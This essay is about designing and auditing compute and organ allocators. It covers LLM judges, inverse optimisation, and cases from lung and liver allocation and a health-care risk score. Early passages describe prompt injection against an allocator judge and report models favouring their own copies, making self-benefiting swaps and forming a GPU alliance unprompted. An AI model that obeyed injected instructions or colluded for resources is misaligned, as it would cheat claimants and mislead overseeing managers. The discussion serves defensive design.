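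A request can also contain hidden instructions for the model, an attack known as *prompt injection*. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports tests from December 2026 by the safety company Gray Swan. Within 15 attempts, such attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against NVIDIA's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The tests covered AI agents in general, not allocators, but claimants have a strong motive to attack an allocator and can usually submit repeated requests.

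One defence is to have a separate model extract the facts from each request into a standard form, so that the judge never reads the original. This removes most of the persuasive writing and makes hidden instructions less likely to reach the judge, though they could still manipulate the model that fills in the form. It also removes some of the detail that was the reason for using a language model. A company could keep some of that detail by letting the first model add unusual facts to the form, each with the evidence that would confirm it. For example, a claim that Friday's release depends on the results is easy to check against the release plan.

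### A judge with an interest

A judge might also favour text that it or a related model wrote. If a Claude model ranks requests from teams that use Claude and teams that use GPT, even a slight preference for familiar phrasing would shift hours to the Claude teams every day. The tests above can't show whether this happens, because the workers in Shi and colleagues' town had anonymous three-letter names and every proposal that Baig and colleagues used came from the same Claude model. A company can test for this by having two models rewrite the same requests and checking whether the judge's ranking changes.

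The conflict is more direct when the judge rules on requests for hours from itself or from other agents running on the same model. In *Fair Like Us?*, most models never accepted a swap that helped someone else but left them worse off, though a substantial share of people did. Three of the models were also significantly more likely than people to make swaps that benefited only themselves. The agents that formed an alliance over a single GPU did so without anyone suggesting it. It seems sensible for managers to set the judge's compute budget and to have someone else judge requests from its copies.

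### Dividing the work between model, rule and people

The simplest design lets the model decide. The model can consider facts that nobody thought to include on a form, and managers don't have to agree on weights first. This is reasonable when mistakes are small and easy to undo, such as when choosing which of one researcher's own jobs should run first. Judging requests also costs money. Shi and colleagues spent $925 on Claude Opus 4.1, or roughly 15 cents per assignment. That is trivial for a 500-hour training run but may be more than a short chatbot answer is worth. For larger decisions between teams, the evidence so far is against this design, because the objective can change when someone rewords the question or shortens the reasoning.

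In a second design, the model estimates the inputs and a fixed rule makes the allocation. For instance, the model might extract from the training team's request that the run needs all 500 hours or none, and the rule would then allocate on that basis. The managers keep control of the weights and floors, and when an allocation looks wrong, they can find the number that caused it.

The rule also limits how much damage a wrong estimate can do. In the AI company's example, the last hours go to requests worth 4 each, and exploratory research is worth 3. If a persuasive proposal raises the model's estimate for research to 3.9, the allocation stays the same. If it raises the estimate to 4.5, 100 hours move from safety evaluations to research and the true total falls by 100. Above 6, the loss is 700, the same as when the research team exaggerated its own claim. Managers can therefore have someone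 review only the estimates where a plausible error would change the allocation.

Estimates need one further correction. When an allocator picks the highest of many uncertain estimates, it tends to pick those that are too high, even if the model is right on average. The usual remedy is to move each estimate towards the average:

corrected estimate = average + r × (estimate − average)

Here r is the share of the variation in estimates that comes from real differences rather than error. Suppose the average request is worth 5 an hour. The model estimates that a research project is worth 9, but its research estimates are poor (r = 0.25). It estimates that a customer's job is worth 7, with r = 0.9. The corrected values are 6 and 6.8, so the customer's job goes first. Managers can calculate r by comparing old estimates with how things turned out, though for research that may take years. The correction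 will undervalue unusual projects that really are worth 9, which is another reason to give exploratory research a floor.

This design works only if the model estimates matters of fact, such as how many customers are waiting or whether a job can run on older chips. If the managers ask it for "the value of this request", the model is again setting the objective, and the rule only applies the model's judgment.

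People should probably decide the few requests that are large and disputed, with advice from the model. Someone is then accountable for the decision and can consider aims that nobody has written down. A food charity in Pittsburgh already works this way, with a dispatcher choosing from the twelve recipients that a program ranks highest. People also seem to judge research proposals better than models do, at least in clear cases.

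The model's advice has to be presented in a way that doesn't make people's judgement worse. A committee that adopts the model's choice whenever the two disagree will be exactly as accurate as the model. Committee members could record their own scores before they see the model's, or the model could give no verdict and only list missing facts, weak assumptions and passages that someone may have misread. Misreading was one of the reasons the researchers in Baig and colleagues' study disagreed, and a model could catch it.

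People are much slower, however. At ten minutes per proposal, one person can review about 48 in an eight-hour day, while Google's market reallocates its chips about once a minute. A company that uses people will have to save them for judging the largest requests and setting the weights in the rule that handles the rest.

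## Checking that the allocator does what was asked

An allocator can hand out every hour of compute on time and still follow the wrong objective. Its records list which requests it served and which it turned down, so an auditor can begin by working out what values would explain those decisions.

### Working back from decisions to weights

Suppose an auditor at the AI company with 1,000 GPU-hours finds this allocation in the records:

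| | Hours in the records | Best allocation by the managers' values |
|---|---:|---:|
| Customer serving | 400 | 400 |
| Training run | 500 | 500 |
| Safety evaluations | 50 | 100 |
| Exploratory research | 50 | 0 |
| Total value | 7,350 | 7,400 |

The safety team wanted more hours, and the allocator could have given it the 50 hours that went to research. If the allocator was maximizing total value, it must have counted an hour of research as worth at least as much as an hour of safety evaluations. The managers had set the value of an hour at 4 for evaluations and 3 for research, so the allocator acted as though research were worth at least 4. The total value is less than 1% below the best possible, so someone who watched only the total would probably miss the problem.

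This kind of reasoning is called *inverse optimisation*. The survey *Inverse Optimization* (2021) defines it as starting with decisions and finding an objective or constraints that would make them the best, at least approximately, whereas ordinary optimisation starts with an objective and finds the best decision. One way is to find the values closest to the managers' own that fit the records. Here a total change of 1 is enough. Research could rise from 3 to 4, evaluations could fall from 4 to 3, or both could move to 3.5.

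The auditor can't tell from the records which of these is right. The records would also fit a 50-hour minimum for research that somebody added without telling the auditor. Customer serving could be worth 10 or 100, since it gets all its hours either way. More records of the same situation may not help, because many objectives can lead to the same best decision. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) studies this problem for repeated, noisy observations.

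The auditor therefore needs data from days when circumstances were different. If supply rises to 1,100 hours and all the extra hours go to safety evaluations, research probably has a floor. If research gets some of them, the allocator is probably using the wrong values. The auditor can also read the program's settings, but an error in the code or data can make the program act on other values. A committee or a language model may have no written weights.

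A claimant may rank high because it benefits more or because the allocator gives its benefit more weight. A priority of 12 could mean a benefit of 12 with a weight of 1, or a benefit of 4 with a weight of 3. In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) separate benefit from weight in the ranking used by PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme. The programme gave priority to indigenous households, but these households benefited so much more than others that the ranking is consistent with giving them the same weight, or even a lower one. The ranking did imply extra weight for poorer, larger and less educated households, which broadly matches the preferences of Mexican residents the researchers surveyed in 2023.

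To make this separation, an auditor needs evidence about benefits that doesn't come from the ranking, ideally from a randomized trial. An AI company could give extra hours to a few randomly chosen requests that just missed the cut-off and measure the results.

Recovered weights can surprise the people who wrote the rules. Until 2023, the US system for donated lungs sorted patients into 36 classes by distance from the donor, age and blood type. Within each class, it ranked most patients by a medical score from 0 to 100. Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, fitted a single formula to 6,466 ranked lists from 2018. For adults with the donor's own blood type, it was:

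priority = 0.04 × medical score − 0.007 × distance in nautical miles + 1.008

In the fitted formula, being 143 nautical miles closer counted as much as 25 more points of medical need. The actual rules had no such exchange rate, because patients in a nearer zone came first and distance within a zone did not matter. A patient with a score of 50 who was 200 miles away came before one with a score of 90 who was 251 miles away, because the first zone ended at 250 miles. The formula reverses that order. It describes the average effect of the rules, which Stewart and colleagues warn may differ from what policymakers intended. The committee designing a new system could compare the formula with the priorities that people gave when asked directly.

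### Checking what the numbers measure

The right weights don't help if they apply to the wrong quantity. Many US health systems use software to choose patients for programmes that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted the cost of their care.

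The researchers obtained the software's scores and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for its care programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help.

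Across the whole sample, Black patients had on average 58% more active chronic illnesses than White patients, but their care cost only 12% more because they had less access to it. A program can therefore predict cost accurately for both groups and still underestimate how ill Black patients are. An auditor who tested only the accuracy of the cost predictions would have found little wrong.

To measure the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients automatically identified for enrolment from 17.7% to 46.5%.

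To correct this, the researchers trained a new version to predict active chronic illnesses instead of cost, and the Black share of the highest-risk group rose from 14.1% to 26.7%. The program's developer then confirmed the original problem in its own data on about 3.7 million patients and worked with the researchers on a score that combined predictions of health and cost. Under the original score, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic illnesses in total than White patients with the same scores. The combined score cut this excess to 7,758, an 84% reduction. This was an experiment, so a hospital that buys such a program still has to check what its version predicts.

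Leaving out race isn't enough to prevent the problem, because other data reflect unequal treatment. Kusner and Loftus make this point in a 2020 comment, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, and recommend modelling what causes the differences in the data. They acknowledge that a data set alone usually can't show which causal model is right.

A compute allocator could make the same mistake by estimating a team's need from its past use. If the safety team needed 200 hours a day last quarter but got only 100, the records show that it used 100. The allocator will predict that the team needs 100 and grant that amount, so next quarter's records will seem to confirm the prediction. To detect this, the auditor needs a measure that doesn't depend on earlier allocations, such as the number of required tests the team hasn't yet run.

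### Finding people who cannot score well

A formula may measure the right thing and still leave some people with little chance, whatever their circumstances. Since March 2018 the UK has used a *Transplant Benefit Score* to rank many of the adults waiting for a liver. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, defines the score as a difference between two estimates:

score = five-year survival with this liver − five-year survival on the waiting list

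Suppose a 30-year-old could expect to live for 4.5 of the next five years with the liver and 2.5 without it, and a 65-year-old for 4.2 with it and 1.7 without it. Their scores are the differences, 2.0 and 2.5, so the older patient gets the liver. The scores would be the same even if the transplant gave the younger patient another 30 years beyond those five and the older patient another 8, because only the first five years count.

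Patient groups object to this in PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025). They say the five-year cap underestimates the benefit for younger people, and ask the health service to consider giving more emphasis to later years. They also quote research which found that the formula predicted more benefit for some older patients who weren't ill enough to meet the UK's minimum criteria for a transplant than for many younger patients with severe disease. The cap can't fully explain this, since severe disease should threaten a young person's life within five years too. An auditor should therefore check the survival estimates as well as the cap.

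Liver cancer patients can score low for a different reason. Many still have fairly good liver function when they join the list, so they have less to gain within five years. If a transplant now would prevent a death in the fourth year, the score counts only about one extra year, even if the patient would go on to live for twenty.

In the health service's own evaluation, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024) defend the scheme by its overall results. They found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years and that survival after transplants did not suffer, both aims of the scheme. Older patients also received a larger share of the livers, which made death rates more equal across ages. The researchers say the service investigates signs that some patients may be at a disadvantage.

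This doesn't answer the patient groups' objection, because overall results can improve while one group does worse. The overall improvement has also varied. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025) reports that 6% to 12% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, depending on the year they joined, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme.

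If the cap were removed and every future year counted, a 65-year-old would almost always rank below a 30-year-old, however ill the older patient was. Forecasts also become less reliable further into the future. A ten-year horizon might be a reasonable compromise. Statisticians can calculate the effects of each horizon, but someone else has to decide how much a young person's later years should count against an older person's next few.

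The health service has changed the estimates while keeping the cap. When statisticians first tried to update them, they got unexpected results. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* paper on the update traces these to the model's use of the earliest year of registration as its baseline. Advisers agreed in 2021 to use the most recent group of years instead, and the new estimates took effect in October 2022. In May 2023, after discussions in the monitoring committee, the service also stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital, although that factor had been statistically significant.

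An auditor can look for similar problems by giving the program invented claimants. For each group, she can vary every other characteristic and record the highest score. If even the most urgent 25-year-old can't reach the score usually needed to get a liver, the formula has in effect excluded 25-year-olds. At an AI company, the same test might show that no project lasting more than a quarter can win any hours, because the objective counts only results from the current quarter.

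### Watching the results after launch

Some faults appear only when real people start using the system. On 9 March 2023, the US replaced its 36 classes of lung patients with a single score out of 100. OPTN's *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023), from the network that sets US transplant rules, gives the weights:

| What the score counts | Maximum weight |
|---|---:|
| Expected survival on the waiting list | 25 |
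| Expected survival after a transplant | 25 |
| Being under 18 | 20 |
| Blood type | 5 |
| Antibodies that rule out some donors | 5 |
| Height | 5 |
| Having been a living donor | 5 |
| Travel and distance | 10 |

People with blood type O can receive lungs only from type O donors, who are about half of all donors, while type O lungs can go to patients of any blood type. The score was supposed to compensate for this, but it gave type O patients only 0.455 of the 5 points for blood type. The designers had used a steep curve that reserved most of the points for patients who could accept almost no donors, and no blood type rules out more than about half. Blood type could therefore change a patient's score by less than half a point, despite its published weight of 5. An auditor should check the range of points that real claimants receive, as well as the maximum.

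The committee had considered giving blood type more weight but decided against it because simulations in 2021 predicted that type O patients would get more transplants under every version of the new score. The simulations were wrong because they let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type. HRSA, the US agency that oversees the network, reports in *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase* that the live system had the correct safeguards. Nobody received incompatible lungs, but type O patients lost some compatible ones to other patients.

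| | Three months before | Three months after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Transplants for type O patients | 308 | 276 |
| Type O patients' share of all transplants | 45.8% | 35.4% |
| Share of type O lungs that went to type O patients | 86.3% | 67.5% |

About half the people on the waiting list had type O blood in both periods. The drop from 308 to 276 could be chance, but their share of the roughly 700 transplants per period fell by ten percentage points, which is almost certainly not chance. The network noticed because the committee's monitoring plan included transplants by blood type. A single figure for all patients would have looked like good news. The Chicago Tribune's *Error in new lung transplant algorithm harmed sick and dying patients* (2024) reports that in the first six months, total lung transplants rose by 11.2% and fewer people died waiting.

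Correction took eleven weeks from the monitoring report of 13 July, which was fairly quick, but it came more than six months after launch, a long time for someone who needs a lung. The committee reviewed 11 alternative scales, published its proposal on 24 August and allowed two weeks for public comment. The board approved the change on 22 September, and it took effect on 27 September. The new scale gave type O patients the full 5 points, type B patients 2.24 and type A patients 0.30.

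*Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025) compares the periods before and after the change. The transplant rate for type O patients rose by 29% but remained the lowest of any blood type. The researchers estimate that if the new points had applied from the start, type O patients would have had about 58 more transplants and five fewer deaths, while patients of types A and B would have had about five more deaths. The main argument for the correction is therefore that it divided the lungs more fairly. Lyden and colleagues work for the registry whose staff built the faulty simulation, though the results aren't especially favorable to it.

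The change also unintentionally narrowed the gap in transplant rates between taller and shorter patients. Before the change, a patient 175 cm tall had a transplant rate 65% higher than one 160 cm tall. Afterwards, the difference was 42%. In a combined score, adding points for one characteristic changes how much every other characteristic matters, so an auditor checking a correction should look beyond the group it was meant to help.

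People still disagree about how many patients the error affected. The network reported a shortfall of about 35 transplants in the first three months, and a University of Colorado team calculated 138 in total. Transplant surgeons complained that the network had buried the error in the middle of a report. The network refused to publish its analysis of the cause because it believes people speak more openly in confidential reviews. That may justify keeping the interviews private, but the network could still tell patients what went wrong, how many people it affected and how sure the network is of the number.

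### What makes correction possible

The lung committee could test alternatives quickly because it had the original ranked lists. It reordered the lists from March to July under each new scale and assumed that the patient in the same position on the list would accept the lungs. A company can *replay* its allocator's decisions in the same way if it keeps every request, the supply, the weights and the version of the program. Google could do this for its chip market if it kept the bids and demands that determine each allocation. If a language model judged the requests, the company also has to keep the full text of each request, the instructions and the model's output, because the same model may produce a different output next time.

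A replay before the launch might well have caught the lung error, since the real lists already left out patients with the wrong blood type. The simulation recreated the matching process but omitted that rule. An auditor can test a simulation by searching its results for allocations that the real system would forbid. Here, a single transplant from a type A donor to a type O patient would have revealed the mistake.

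But a replay can't show how people will change their behaviour. Surgeons may refuse lungs from farther away, and teams will write different requests when the rules change. Managers can learn a little more from a *trial run*, in which the new allocator runs alongside the old one for a few weeks without its decisions taking effect. They can then examine the requests where the two allocators' decisions differ. Even small updates need such a test. In September 2019, a change to the UK's kidney and pancreas schemes accidentally changed which patients appeared on the lists for livers. Nobody had tested it, and it stayed in place for eight days.

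Someone also needs the authority to change a weight or floor when the evidence supports it. A company could name an owner for each one and record why the owner chose it, what evidence would justify changing it and when the next review is due. The head of the training team should probably not own the safety floor. Each important input needs an owner too. In lung allocation, for example, the committee responsible for the points relied on another organization's simulation.

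Claimants may notice a fault before monitoring detects it. One type O patient wrote to the transplant network after five months on the list without even a false alarm about a donor. An appeal can correct a wrong fact, such as a missing test result or a job's true deadline. It can also show that the formula leaves something out. If ten teams appeal because the allocator ignores dependencies between jobs, correcting their allocations won't help the next team with the same problem. Someone should sort appeals by cause and send the recurring ones to the owner of the rule. Claimants need to see their own scores and the reasons for them, or only people with inside knowledge will know when to appeal.

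### When overrides hide the fault

People also need the power to override an allocator, because no formula covers every emergency. Each override should have a named person responsible for it, a stated reason and an end time. When Texas set its electricity price by hand, the dispute was about when the override should end. If people override an allocator every day, the results can look acceptable while its objective stays wrong.

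Suppose the AI company's allocator gives exploratory research nothing, and a manager moves 50 hours to it every morning. The monthly report shows research getting 50 hours a day, so nobody asks why its value is 3 or whether it should have a floor. Research stops when the manager goes on holiday. An auditor who infers the allocator's weights from the final allocations will also get them wrong, because those allocations reflect the manager's priorities too.

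Something like this may have happened with lungs. Doctors can ask a national board for an exception if they think a patient's score is too low, and type O patients received a disproportionate share of exceptions. Lyden and colleagues suggest that the difference between blood types might have been even larger without them, especially before the correction. The exceptions helped the patients who got them but may also have made the fault in the score look smaller than it was.

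An auditor should calculate two sets of results, one from the allocator alone and one after managers' overrides. Which teams the overrides favour is more informative than how many overrides there are. If 40 overrides in a month favour many different teams, the formula may just be missing details about individual jobs. If 36 of the 40 move hours to safety evaluations, the weight on safety is probably too low, or the safety team needs a guaranteed minimum.

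The owner of the weight could review the 36 overrides, decide which she would approve for any team in the same position, and change the rule to cover those. The company shouldn't simply train the allocator to copy the overrides, because they may reflect which team leader complains most effectively as well as what the company needs. If overrides continue at the same rate after the rule changes, either the new rule is still wrong or somebody is using overrides to avoid it.
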